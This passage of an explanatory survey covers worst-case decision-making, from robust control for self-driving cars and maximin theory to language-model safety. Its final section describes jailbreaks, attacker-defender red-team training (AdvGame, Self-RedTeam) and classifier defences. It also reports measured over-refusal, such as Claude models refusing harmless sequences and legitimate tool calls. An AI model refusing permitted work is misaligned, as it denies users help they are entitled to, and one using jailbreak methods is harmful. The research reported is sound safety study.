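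*V*(*x*, *b*) = min{ *g*(*x*), max over *u* of min over *d* in *D̂*(*x*, *b*) of *V*(*x*′, *b*′) },

where *x*′ and *b*′ are the next state and belief. (Their full version also requires the car to reach a destination.) The opponent's action now changes what the car believes as well as where the person is. A good controller takes this into account and may steer so as to make the person reveal their type. The opponent, for its part, may move so as to keep its type hidden.

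Hu and colleagues first solved a five-variable version on a grid. The table gives the share of 1,000 trials that ended in failure and the average time the car needed.

| Method | Failures, hypothesis true | Time | Failures, hypothesis false | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the most probable type | 11% | 4.5 s | 16.4% | 4.5 s |
| Ignore types that are improbable now | 3.1% | 5.2 s | 3.7% | 5.1 s |
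| Guard against all types | 0% | 6.3 s | 0% | 6.3 s |
| Deception Game | 0% | 4.7 s | 3.3% | 4.8 s |

When the hypothesis was true, inference saved a quarter of the time without reducing safety. In the trials where it was false, the opponent could use the actions of types whose probability was as low as 5 percent. The car using inference then failed in 3.3 percent of trials, while the method that guarded against all types still never failed.

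### When the less cautious filter is safer

The full version of the problem has 18 variables, including beliefs about where the person is heading, so Hu and colleagues trained both players with the ISAACS method. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) summarises the main test of 1,000 trials. With inference, the car was safe in 94.3 percent of trials and completed 99.8 percent, compared with 77.7 and 37.6 percent without it. These completion rates apparently count only runs longer than ten seconds as incomplete. If collisions and departures from the road also count as incomplete, the completion rates from the original results are 94.1 percent with inference and 15.4 percent without it.

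The filter without inference guards against every action that the other filter guards against, and more, so it should be at least as safe, and on the grid it was. Its failures in the larger problem therefore probably come mostly from imperfect training. A controller learns little from an opponent that it can hardly ever beat, and an opponent that may be a pedestrian and a Segway rider at the same time is very hard to beat. The starting states may also have contributed. Some of them could be safe against a plausible opponent but not against one that can do everything, and from those the more cautious controller has no guarantee. Hesitating also keeps the car near the person it is trying to avoid for longer.

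The results against other opponents suggest that inference helps as long as its assumption holds. The table shows failures, with the share of trials that failed or ran out of time in brackets.

| Opponent | Without inference | With inference |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to exploit beliefs, within the inferred bound | 22.3% (84.6%) | 5.7% (5.9%) |
| The same opponent, free to leave the bound | 8.1% (84.4%) | 36.4% (36.4%) |
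| Adversary trained without beliefs | 7.4% (81.2%) | 1.0% (1.5%) |
| Person heading for a goal, with some randomness | 5.2% (54.5%) | 0.5% (0.7%) |

Inference made the car safer against three of the four opponents, but much less safe against the one that violated the inference hypothesis. In the first column, the filter without inference failed less often when the opponent had more freedom, which could not happen if the opponent played perfectly. The failure rates therefore depend on how well each opponent had learned to attack as well as on the quality of the filters.

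### Hiding one's type

The opponent that stayed within the inferred bound still learned to deceive. In one trial, the person spent 4.4 seconds alternating between movements typical of a pedestrian and of a Segway rider, so the car could not rule out either. The car then deliberately turned left. The person moved to block it in a direction a Segway rider cannot move, which revealed that they were a pedestrian. Since a pedestrian could not get back quickly enough, the car turned right and passed in front.

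The car could win this contest because the safety game accounted for an opponent that hides its type, but it did not account for one that breaks the hypothesis. Suppose a rider moves the Segway at a pedestrian's pace until the car's estimate of the probability that they are a rider drops to 10 percent, and then accelerates to 5 metres per second. The car will soon correct its estimate, but by then the filter has let it drive to a place that is safe only if the person is a pedestrian. A higher threshold ε makes the filter less cautious and this trick easier. With ε = 0, the filter guards against all types regardless of what the car has observed.

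In June 2026, Hu certified the 18-variable filter statistically, without relying on the inference hypothesis. In 20,000 simulated runs against a trained opponent, the car failed 438 times, which certifies a safety rate of 97.34 percent with very high confidence. Inference had gone wrong in 338 of those failures. Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict, from the starting state, whether inference would hold throughout the run, and excluded the states where it predicted an inference error. The car then failed in 107 of 20,000 runs, 101 of which involved inference errors, and the certified rate rose to 99.21 percent.

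The higher rate applies to a smaller set of states. The classifier rejected about 4.7 percent of starting states, where the car must hand control to a human driver or a more cautious filter. It also reduced failures that occurred despite correct inference from 100 to 6, so it evidently screened out some starts that were dangerous for reasons other than faulty inference. Raising the safety value required at the start can achieve the same certified rate without a classifier, but Hu found that this rejects far more states. Either way, the certificate covers only encounters with the one opponent used in the tests. Hu argues that less aggressive opponents should not cause more failures, which is plausible but not part of the proof.

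### Agreeing on what is reasonable

Carmakers cannot infer the type of every driver on a crowded motorway, and they cannot design a car that avoids every collision. A car surrounded by others in the middle lane has nowhere to go if one of them swerves into it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) therefore proposes a weaker goal. Its rules, called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), require that a self-driving car never cause a collision, given fixed assumptions about how others may reasonably behave.

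The best-known rule sets the distance to the car in front. It assumes that the front car may brake at up to *B*. During a response time ρ, the car behind may still be accelerating at up to α, and after that it brakes at *b* or more. The minimum gap is

*v*ᵣρ + ½αρ² + (*v*ᵣ + αρ)²/(2*b*) − *v*_f²/(2*B*),

where *v*ᵣ is the speed of the rear car and *v*_f the speed of the front car. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the front car.

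Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, α = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10.25 metres before braking, reaching 21 metres per second, and then another 441/8, or about 55.1, metres while braking. The front car covers 400/16 = 25 metres. The gap must therefore be 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres, about two seconds of driving at the initial speed.

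The table shows how the gap depends on *B*, the bound on the other driver. It also shows how many cars per hour one lane can carry at this speed if every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap.

| Hardest braking assumed of the front car | Minimum gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 32 m | 1,940 |
| 8 m/s² | 40 m | 1,590 |
| 10 m/s² | 45 m | 1,430 |
| Stops instantly | 65 m | 1,020 |

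Guarding against a front car that stops dead, for instance because it hits a fallen tree, would reduce the lane's capacity by more than a third compared with assuming *B* = 8. Nobody expects human drivers to leave that much room, and RSS does not require automated cars to do so.

RSS leaves open what the right numbers are. An industry standard, IEEE 2846 (2022), lists the kinds of assumptions about other road users that a safety model must at least consider in common driving situations. These include how fast others may go, how hard they may brake or accelerate, and how long they may take to respond. The assumptions should cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, but developers and regulators have to choose the numerical limits themselves.

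Whoever chooses these numbers also decides how much risk remains for everyone on the road. If the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared when the rule assumed at most 8, a rear car that brakes at only 4 will hit it, and the people in both cars may be hurt. Under RSS the rear car is not at fault, but the law in many places presumes that the driver behind is. A bound set by convention can settle who is to blame, but it doesn't reduce the harm from behaviour outside it. The rear car might still avoid the collision by braking harder than the rule requires. At 8 metres per second squared, it would need only about 38 metres to stop, less than the 40-metre gap. But the guarantee doesn't assume this, and the car may not be able to brake that hard on a wet road.

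### Allowing what the data could not rule out

Economists face a similar problem when they advise a central bank whose model of the economy is probably somewhat wrong. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted robust control to this case and set out their approach in *Robustness* (2008). The decision-maker has a best-estimate probability model *p*, and an adversary may replace it with another model *q*. The problem is to find

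max over π of min over *q* of E_*q*[payoff], subject to E_*q*[log(*q*/*p*)] ≤ η.

The quantity E_*q*[log(*q*/*p*)] is the *relative entropy* of *q* with respect to *p*. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as data from *q* become easier to tell apart from data from *p*. Seo and Bajcsy use the same measure for their latent disturbances.

Hansen and Sargent choose the limit η by asking how well a statistician could tell the models apart. Suppose a coin toss decides whether *p* or *q* generates a set of data as long as the actual record, and the statistician picks the model under which the data are more probable. The share of wrong guesses is the *detection-error probability*. It is 50 percent for identical models and close to zero for very different ones. If it is at least 10 percent, say, the decision-maker has reason to worry about *q*, because *q* could easily have gone undetected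 in the available data.

Suppose that in the best-estimate model of the braking car, disturbances are independent across measurements and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 metres per second squared. The adversary may shift the mean to *w*. With *n* measurements, the detection-error probability is Φ(−*w*√*n*/4), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Setting this probability to 10 percent gives *w* = 5.13/√*n*.

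| Measurements | Largest hidden shift *w* | Stopping distance from 20 m/s with this shift |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.03 m/s² | 28.7 m |
| 100 | 0.51 m/s² | 26.7 m |
| 10,000 | 0.05 m/s² | 25.2 m |

The adversary weakens as the data accumulate, and the designer doesn't have to guess a physical limit. With 10,000 measurements, the car needs hardly more than the 25 metres it would need without any disturbance. These distances leave out the random variation around the mean.

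The approach works less well for rare disasters. Suppose the adversary leaves the mean alone but adds a 1 percent chance, at each measurement, of a gust at least ten standard deviations strong. A set of 100 measurements would contain no such gust 37 percent of the time, so the detection-error probability is about 18 percent. This model is therefore harder to detect than the shift of 0.51. Yet its relative entropy over the 100 measurements is about 48, compared with 3.3 for the shift, because such a gust is almost impossible under the best-estimate model. A limit on relative entropy that just allows the shift would exclude the gust, even though the gust could easily be absent from the data. If the best-estimate model gives an event zero probability, any model that makes the event possible has infinite relative entropy, so the adversary can never use it.

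### Rare events and opponents that adapt

All these methods base their assumptions about future disturbances on past experience. The quadrotor's measurements showed no sign of the fan before someone switched it on. Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that their adversary can't produce outcomes that the world model hasn't learned to represent. A car that classifies people only as pedestrians or Segway riders has no category for a cyclist. The limits that a regulator considers reasonable presumably reflect how people have driven so far.

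More data helps with rare events, but slowly, since it takes about three million uneventful trips to show that something happens less than once in a million trips. For such events, a physical limit is often a better guide than recorded data, because it holds even in cases no one has measured. For example, no car can brake harder than its tyres and the road allow.

More data may not help against an opponent that adapts. Hu's certificate assumes that the filter's actions do not change the distribution of encounters. But if pedestrians learn that self-driving cars always yield, they may step into the road more often, and data collected earlier would no longer describe their behavior. A deliberate adversary can also behave mildly while the designer collects data.

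Hu recommends switching to a more cautious filter whenever inference seems unreliable. This protects the car only if the system detects the problem in time. In the basic version of the method, the classifier checks only the start of an encounter, so an opponent who begins in a familiar way and changes tactics later would pass the check.

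## Maximin and the decision rules that compete with it

Evidence can narrow the set of disturbances a designer has to consider, but the designer still needs a reason to prepare for the most harmful one that remains. The reason is obvious when an opponent wants the system to fail. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether it makes sense to choose by the worst case when the disturbance comes from something with no such aim, such as wind.

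*Maximin* rates each act by its worst possible outcome and picks the act with the highest rating. Abraham Wald brought it into statistics. According to MacTutor, his first paper on the general decision problem introduced the principle of minimising the maximum risk, where "risk" means expected loss. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, quote his later view that the principle is generally reasonable when a probability distribution over the possibilities "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter".

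### One choice under four rules

Suppose a courier can send a parcel by van or by drone. The van earns 10 in any weather. The drone earns 100 in calm weather and 9 in a storm. A courier who follows maximin picks the van, because the van earns at least 10 and the drone could earn only 9.

*Minimax regret*, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, picks the act whose largest regret is smallest. The regret of an act in a given state is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state. The drone's regret is 1 in a storm and the van's is 90 in calm weather, so the rule picks the drone.

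*Expected value* weights each payoff by its probability. If a storm has probability *p*, the drone earns 100 − 91*p* on average, so it beats the van when *p* is below 90/91, or about 98.9 percent.

*Conditional value at risk* is the average over the worst share α of outcomes. With α = 10 percent and a 1 percent chance of a storm, the drone's worst tenth of outcomes consists of all the storms and some calm days, so its rating is (0.01 × 9 + 0.09 × 100)/0.10 = 90.9.

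Now suppose a storm would instead make the drone crash and ruin the courier, with a payoff of −1,000. The table shows each rule's choice, with its figures for the van and the drone in brackets.

| Rule | Drone earns 9 in a storm | Drone earns −1,000 in a storm |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Van (10, 9) | Van (10, −1,000) |
| Minimax regret | Drone (90, 1) | Van (90, 1,010) |
| Expected value, 1% chance of a storm | Drone (10, 99.1) | Drone (10, 89) |
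| Expected value, 50% chance | Drone (10, 54.5) | Van (10, −450) |
| Conditional value at risk, 1% chance | Drone (10, 90.9) | Van (10, −10) |
| Conditional value at risk, 50% chance | Van (10, 9) | Van (10, −1,000) |

In both columns, maximin gives up a possible gain of 90 to avoid a loss, which is 1 in one column and 1,010 in the other. It only ranks the worst outcomes, so the courier doesn't need to know how likely a storm is or how much worse ruin is than a late parcel. The other rules depend on the size of the loss, and all except minimax regret also need a probability.

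Minimax regret has a different weakness, which is that an option it rejects can still change its choice among the others. Suppose the courier, back in the case where the drone earns 9 in a storm, can also place a bet that pays 100 in a storm and nothing in calm weather. The largest regrets are now 90 for the van, 91 for the drone and 100 for the bet, so adding the bet switches the courier's choice from the drone to the van. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommends minimax regret for elected decision-makers who may have to justify themselves afterwards.

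### Axioms for caution about probabilities

Gilboa and Schmeidler's argument for maximin starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and another holds 100 black and red balls in an unknown mix. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn pays $100. Many people don't care which colour they bet on but prefer the urn with the known mix. No single probability explains this preference, because black and red would each have to be less than 50 percent likely in the unknown urn, yet the two must add up to 100 percent.

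Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that such people hold a set *C* of probability distributions and rate an act *f* by its lowest expected utility,

min over *P* in *C* of E_*P*[*u*(*f*)],

where *u* measures how much they value each outcome. If the share of black balls could be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent, a bet on either colour in the unknown urn is worth $30 by this rule, taking dollars as utility. A bet on the known urn is worth $50.

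They derive the rule from conditions on a person's preferences. Most are standard, such as that the preferences are transitive and that an act at least as good in every state ranks at least as high. Two concern uncertainty:

- *Uncertainty aversion*: if two acts are equally good, tossing a coin to decide between them is at least as good as either. Someone who lets a coin pick the colour for the unknown urn wins half the time whatever the mix.
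- *Certainty independence*: mixing two acts with the same sure payoff does not change which is better. Standard expected utility theory requires this for mixing with any act, which would leave no advantage in the coin toss.

They proved that preferences satisfy all the conditions exactly when they follow the minimum rule for some closed, convex set *C*. The theorem doesn't specify how large *C* is. If *C* contains a single distribution, the rule is ordinary expected utility, and if it contains every distribution, the rule is Wald's maximin. A courier who puts the chance of a storm between 0 and 20 percent rates the original drone at 81.8 and flies it. The conditions therefore support caution about unknown probabilities, but not necessarily a choice based on the worst conceivable outcome.

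A person with a set of probabilities doesn't have to judge acts by their minimum expected utility either. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare that rule with rivals such as E-admissibility in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. E-admissibility permits any act that is best for at least one distribution in the set. If a crash means ruin and the chance of a storm is between 5 and 15 percent, E-admissibility permits both the van and the drone, while the minimum rule requires the van.

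The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes another possible explanation for Ellsberg's choices. Al-Najjar and Weinstein propose that people suspect whoever offers a bet of having an advantage over them. Preferring the known urn would then be a habit that makes sense against real opponents, but we could learn little from it about how to prepare for the weather, which is not an opponent.

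### The least favourable belief

The minimax theorem offers a way to judge how reasonable a maximin choice is. Let *b* be a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the possible states. If there are finitely many acts and states and the chooser may randomise,

max over π of min over *b* of E_*b*[payoff of π] = min over *b* of max over π of E_*b*[payoff of π].

The left side is the maximin problem. The right side is the problem of finding the *least favourable belief*, the one under which the best policy's expected payoff is lowest. Both sides equal the same value, *v*. The maximin policy has an expected payoff of at least *v* under every belief, and no policy can exceed *v* under the least favourable one. The maximin policy therefore also maximises expected value for someone who holds the least favourable belief.

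In the courier's original problem, the van earns 10 and the drone averages 100 − 91*p*, where *p* is the probability of a storm. The van is therefore the right choice only if a storm is almost certain, with *p* at least 98.9 percent. If a crash means ruin, the drone's average falls to 100 − 1,100*p*, and the van is justified once *p* reaches 8.2 percent. Maximin recommends the van in both cases. In a place with storms on one day in ten, that recommendation is absurd in the original problem but sensible when a crash means ruin.

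This test also applies to someone who refuses to state any probabilities. Wald (1947) proved in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* that, under weak conditions, for any procedure that isn't best under any belief, there is another that is best under some belief and does at least as well in every state.

Grand-Clément proves a version of the minimax equality for robust decision processes with rectangular uncertainty sets, so a designer can apply the same test to a robot. In the example of the two doors, the least favourable model in the sa-rectangular set has both doors shut. The designer knows that exactly one is open, so the robot is preparing for something that cannot happen. If the adversary replies to the controller and Isaacs's condition fails, the designer would need a belief about how the disturbance responds, for instance that the wind reacts to the steering.

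### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi made the best-known attack on maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), a review of John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls had argued that people who did not know their own place in society would choose its principles by maximin, and would therefore favour whatever is best for the worst-off. Harsanyi describes a choice between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Maximin requires taking the New York job because the plane might crash, however safe the plane and however good the Chicago job. The same reasoning would rule out ever crossing a street.

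Harsanyi wrote that someone who follows maximin in effect gives the worst possibility a probability of one, or nearly one. This can overstate what a single choice implies. If a crash would be ruinous, a storm probability of only 8.2 percent is enough to justify taking the van. But a courier who would take the van no matter how much the drone earned in calm weather would have to be certain of a storm.

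Rawls replied that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for the basic structure of society and not for small decisions. Harsanyi answered that scale was irrelevant to his own examples, since a doctor with one dose of a drug faces the same problem as a country deciding which of several hundred thousand patients to treat. Rawls had given a better defence in the book, where he argued that maximin suits situations in which probabilities are unreliable, gains above the guaranteed minimum matter little, and the other options could end in disaster. The ruinous drone fits this description fairly well, but the Chicago job doesn't. Harsanyi accepted that maximin can be reasonable where it does about as well as expected utility, and recommended it as an approximation in studies of taxation.

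Engineers can reply that they never guard against everything. A car's disturbance bound leaves out meteorites, so the car can still drive. This answers the charge of absurdity, but it means the designer has already used a rough judgement of probability to decide what to leave out.

Another objection is that maximin can turn down a sure gain when it is applied to a series of choices one at a time. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone is offered two bets in turn on the same toss of a coin with unknown bias. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Maximin applied to each bet separately rejects both, since each could lose 10, but accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. Applying maximin to the whole plan instead of to each step avoids this problem. Rejecting both bets would make sense only if an adversary could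 change the coin between them, as it could change the wind between the two legs of the drone's round trip.

### Which possibilities are on the list

A maximin choice can also depend on which unlikely possibilities are listed. If the courier adds the possibility of a bridge closure, in which the van earns 5 and the drone 100, the van's worst outcome becomes 5 while the drone's is still 9. The maximin choice therefore switches to the drone, even if the bridge closes only once in a century. If the list also includes an earthquake that leaves the courier with nothing either way, the two acts tie under maximin. An expected-value calculation would hardly change in either case.

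A common reply is that rules using probabilities also depend on the list of states. Someone with no idea of the probabilities might treat the listed states as equally likely. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, gives an example in which one act pays 8 or 2 and another pays 1 or 7. Their averages are 5 and 4. If the chooser splits the second state in two, say into storms before and after noon, the payoffs become 8, 2, 2 and 1, 7, 7. The averages become 4 and 5, so the preference reverses.

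Gustafsson proves that any rule that avoids this dependence on how states are divided must violate one of the other principles used in the following argument. Suppose act A yields 2 and 1 in two states, and act B yields 1 and 2. If nothing distinguishes the states, the acts are equally good. Splitting the second state gives A = (2, 1, 1) and B = (1, 2, 2), and the acts should still be equally good. Now add act D = (2, 2, 1). It has the same payoffs as B in a different order, so D is as good as B, and therefore as good as A. But D is never worse than A and is better in the middle state, so D should be better than A.

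Maximin is unaffected by splitting, but it rates A and D as equal because both have a worst payoff of 1. Improvements that leave the worst case unchanged don't affect its ranking. Gustafsson's result concerns only splitting, so it doesn't justify maximin's sensitivity to new and improbable states such as the closed bridge. The designer has to defend including or excluding such states.

Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951), written for RAND, studies decision rules through the axioms they satisfy. Puppe and Schlag's *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (2006) shows that his axioms for maximin single it out only if the possible payoffs in different states overlap. Suppose every act pays 0 or 1 in a recession and 10, 20 or 25 in a boom. Maximin prefers an act that pays 1 in a recession and 10 in a boom to one that pays 0 and 20, because the first pays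 one unit more in the recession. A rule that ignores the recession and makes the opposite choice satisfies the same axioms. So when one state is always worse than the others, the axioms don't justify basing the whole decision on it.

### Distributional robustness

Under *distributional robustness*, the designer chooses the policy with the highest expected payoff under the worst distribution within a distance ε of the best estimate. The rule reduces to expected value when ε = 0 and to maximin when ε is large enough. Hansen and Sargent's method is a version that uses relative entropy as the distance. Suppose the best estimate of the chance of a storm is 1 percent, a crash means ruin, and ε is the number of percentage points the adversary may add. With ε = 5, the chance rises to 6 percent and the drone still earns 34 on average. With ε = 10, it rises to 11 percent and the drone's average falls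 to −21, so the courier takes the van.

The courier can use data to set ε. If the courier has recorded one storm in 100 days, the chance of a storm is below about 4.7 percent with 95 percent confidence, so the drone is the better choice. With one storm in 20 days, the estimated chance is 5 percent, and a courier who relied on that estimate would still use the drone. But the 95 percent upper limit is about 22 percent, so the robust choice is the van.

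Conditional value at risk is a rule of this kind. Averaging over the worst share α of outcomes gives the same number as letting an adversary multiply the probability of any state by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still sum to one. With α = 10 percent, a 1 percent chance of a storm becomes 10 percent, and the ruinous drone earns 0.1 × (−1,000) + 0.9 × 100 = −10, as in the table. Like Hansen and Sargent's limit, this one excludes any event whose estimated probability is zero, but an adversary who can add percentage points can make such an event possible.

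All these methods protect an average, so they suit costs that add up over many trips better than failures that must never happen.

More caution does not always improve the worst case. In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) trained controllers to maximise (1/β) log E[exp(β*R*)], where *R* is the total reward and β is negative. For small β, this is roughly the average reward plus β/2 times its variance, so a more negative β penalises variance more heavily. They then computed a lower bound on performance when an attacker distorts the controller's observations within a given budget. Making β more negative raised this bound at first, particularly when the attacker had a large budget. Beyond some point, making β more negative lowered the bound, because the controllers became too cautious to earn much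 reward even under attack.

### Choosing among equally safe policies

Several policies often share the same worst case, so a designer can remove some of maximin's caution without weakening the worst-case guarantee. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give a way to choose among these policies. One policy *strictly dominates* another if it does at least as well under every model in the uncertainty set and better under at least one. A policy is *best-effort* if no other policy strictly dominates it. They look for a policy that is both best-effort and optimal in the worst case, and prove that one always exists if the uncertainty set is s-rectangular.

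In a simple example, a system earns 1 per step in a good state and nothing in a poor one. From the poor state, the first action reaches the good state with probability ξ and the second with probability 2ξ, where ξ is unknown and lies between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case ξ is zero, so the system never leaves the poor state and both actions earn nothing. Maximin therefore ranks them equally, even though the second action is better for every other ξ. If ξ is 0.25 and the discount factor is 0.9, the second action earns a discounted total of 4.5 and the first earns 2.9.

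To find a best-effort policy, the algorithm first computes all policies that are optimal in the worst case. Among these, it keeps the ones that do best under the most favourable model. If only one is left, no other policy can dominate it, since any policy that dominated it would have to match it under both the worst-case and the most favourable models. If several are left, the algorithm compares how quickly their returns rise as the model moves away from the worst case, then makes a similar comparison near the most favourable model.

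Abate and colleagues tested this on a robot crossing a slippery grid. For each direction, the robot had one action with a known chance of slipping and another whose chance was no higher and might be lower. PRISM, a standard program for analysing decision processes, treated the two as equal and usually chose whichever came first in its input. On a grid of 10,000 squares, it picked the better action in 21 to 85 percent of states, depending on the input order. The best-effort method picked it in every state and increased the running time from about 50 seconds to 56. On smaller grids, the running time rose from about two seconds to four.

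The online post *Subagent perfect minimax* describes a related flaw that appears over time. A minimax plan guarantees only a minimum total, so an agent that has been lucky early on can waste later opportunities and still meet that guarantee. The post proposes a remedy similar to requiring good play from every position the agent might reach. Methods that compute a value for every state, such as solving the Isaacs equation, already include much of this requirement.

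The best-effort criterion only breaks ties. The worst case is 10 for the courier's van and 9 for the original drone, so the van remains the only maximin choice. Abate and colleagues suggest extending the criterion to policies whose worst case is within some small ε of the best. With ε = 1, the courier could fly the drone, giving up 1 in a storm to gain 90 in calm weather. But this would slightly weaken the guarantee, and the designer would again have to decide how much of it to trade for better performance on ordinary days.

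## Attackers and defenders in language-model safety

A language model is a neural network that answers questions and carries out tasks in text. Developers train it to refuse certain requests, such as help with making a biological weapon, but some users look for a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets around the refusal. These users closely resemble the assumed adversary of a safety game because they read the model's replies, adjust their prompts and share what works. They are a small minority, though, and a harmless user may send exactly the same words. If a developer treats every user as an attacker, the harmless majority will face needless refusals.

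### Training an attacker and a defender together

Developers commonly train two language models in turns, an attacker and a defender. The attacker learns to write prompts that draw harmful answers from the defender, the defender then trains on those prompts, and the cycle repeats. Self-RedTeam, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a single model in both roles at once, as a zero-sum game. A judge model scores each answer, and the attacker receives the negative of the defender's reward.

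In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue that a zero-sum game gives the attacker the wrong aim. In their method, AdvGame, each round starts with a harmful or a harmless request. The attacker rewords it while keeping its meaning, and the defender answers the reworded version. The defender should help with a harmless request and *deflect* a harmful one, which means offering safe information on a related subject. Gibberish does neither, so in a zero-sum game the attacker can win by making the defender produce it. The table illustrates this for a harmful request, with scores of 0 or 1 for each goal.

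| Defender's answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward, zero-sum | Attacker's reward, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe deflection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful help | 0 | 0 | 1 |

AdvGame rewards the attacker when the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. The two players' rewards no longer add up to zero, and the attacker gets no reward for gibberish. But the defender therefore gets no practice against attacks meant only to make it useless. Withstanding the attacker's best play is enough only if the attacker's reward covers every kind of failure that matters.

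AdvGame also uses separate networks for the attacker and defender, because a model that can write harmful attacks on request is itself unsafe. The judge compares two answers instead of scoring each one, because language models are more reliable at comparing than at scoring. It also rejects rewordings that change the meaning of the request. To steady training, a moving average of each model's recent versions generates the practice rounds.

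### How much of the gain came from the game

Paulus and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The first four rows of the table give the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better. HarmBench and DAN are fixed collections of attacks, while the adaptive attacks search for weaknesses in the model being tested. In the last three rows, higher is better.

| | Qwen, original | Qwen, Self-RedTeam | Qwen, AdvGame | Llama, original | Llama, Self-RedTeam | Llama, AdvGame |
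|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| Adaptive, readable text | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 23.7 | 9.1 |
| Adaptive, unreadable text | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 42.8 | 25.3 | 24.4 |
| Usefulness (Arena-Hard) | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |
| Harmless prompts answered (WildJailbreak) | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
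| Harmless prompts answered (XSTest) | 82.4 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 88.0 |

AdvGame was safer than Self-RedTeam on most of these tests and more useful on Arena-Hard. It had no clear advantage against unreadable attacks, which its attacker never generated during training.

Dropping the zero-sum form explains only part of this. One variant of AdvGame kept the separate networks and swapped rewards but let the judge score answers one at a time, as Self-RedTeam does. On Qwen, 14.9 percent of HarmBench attacks succeeded against the variant, compared with 16.8 percent for Self-RedTeam and 4.7 percent for the full method. The variant's advantage over Self-RedTeam was greater on WildJailbreak, a larger collection of attacks, where the success rate was 22.3 percent for the variant, 41.1 percent for Self-RedTeam and 8.5 percent for the full method.

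Training against an attacker that learned only to format its prompts correctly was still fairly effective, with attack success rates of 5.1 percent on HarmBench and 16.6 percent on WildJailbreak. Removing the moving average weakened the defense far more, with rates of 19.9 and 49.5 percent.

### Refusals as a measurable loss

A language model's needless refusals are easier to count than a safety filter's needless overrides. Testers send harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Linux process, and count how many the model refuses. The refusal rate depends on which prompts they use. AdvGame made Llama refuse three in ten harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, but Llama answered more of the harmless prompts in XSTest than it had before.

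*Ajar* (2026) extends such measurements to *agents*, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. It counts the tool calls that a defence allows beyond what the task requires, and the legitimate calls that it refuses. Counting only the first would favour a defence that refuses everything. With Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions, a defence called CaMeL refused nearly five times as many legitimate calls as another, Permission Assistant. Permission Assistant also allowed the fewest excess calls of the four defences in that comparison, so refusing more legitimate calls did not make a defence better at blocking excess ones.

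In *BioFirewall* (2026), the task was to screen biological sequences for hazards. Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8 percent of toxin sequences and 37.6 percent of harmless ones. Opus 4.8, another Claude model, refused nearly as many toxins (76.4 percent) but far fewer harmless sequences (6.6 percent). A refusal also doesn't show that the model recognised the sequence as a toxin.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found a similar trade-off in coding tests related to cybersecurity. Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more harmless ones.

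Some of this loss comes from the rule that turns a risk estimate into a decision. *Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2026) treats the exchange as a zero-sum game against a user whose intentions the model cannot observe. The program collects several possible answers, estimates how helpful and how risky each one is, and solves a small optimisation problem to find the most helpful choice within a risk limit. If nothing falls within the limit, it refuses. For a question about chemistry at home, it might choose an answer that suggests baking soda and vinegar. The method had the best balance between safety and helpfulness in 14 of 20 combinations of model and test. Using the same risk scores, it also recovered 81 more safe answers than the best filter that blocks everything above a cutoff.

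### The cost of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic also uses *Constitutional Classifiers*, separate programs that monitor a model's conversations and block those that appear to contain dangerous information or requests for it. Anthropic trains these classifiers on examples generated from a written set of rules, called a constitution. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. It also increased computing costs by 23.7 percent and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

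That small increase still affects many users because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose 100 of every million requests are malicious and a classifier catches 95 of them. If it also blocks 0.38 percent of the harmless requests, it wrongly blocks about 3,800. At a rate of 0.05 percent, the number falls to about 500, which is still 84 percent of all the requests it blocks.

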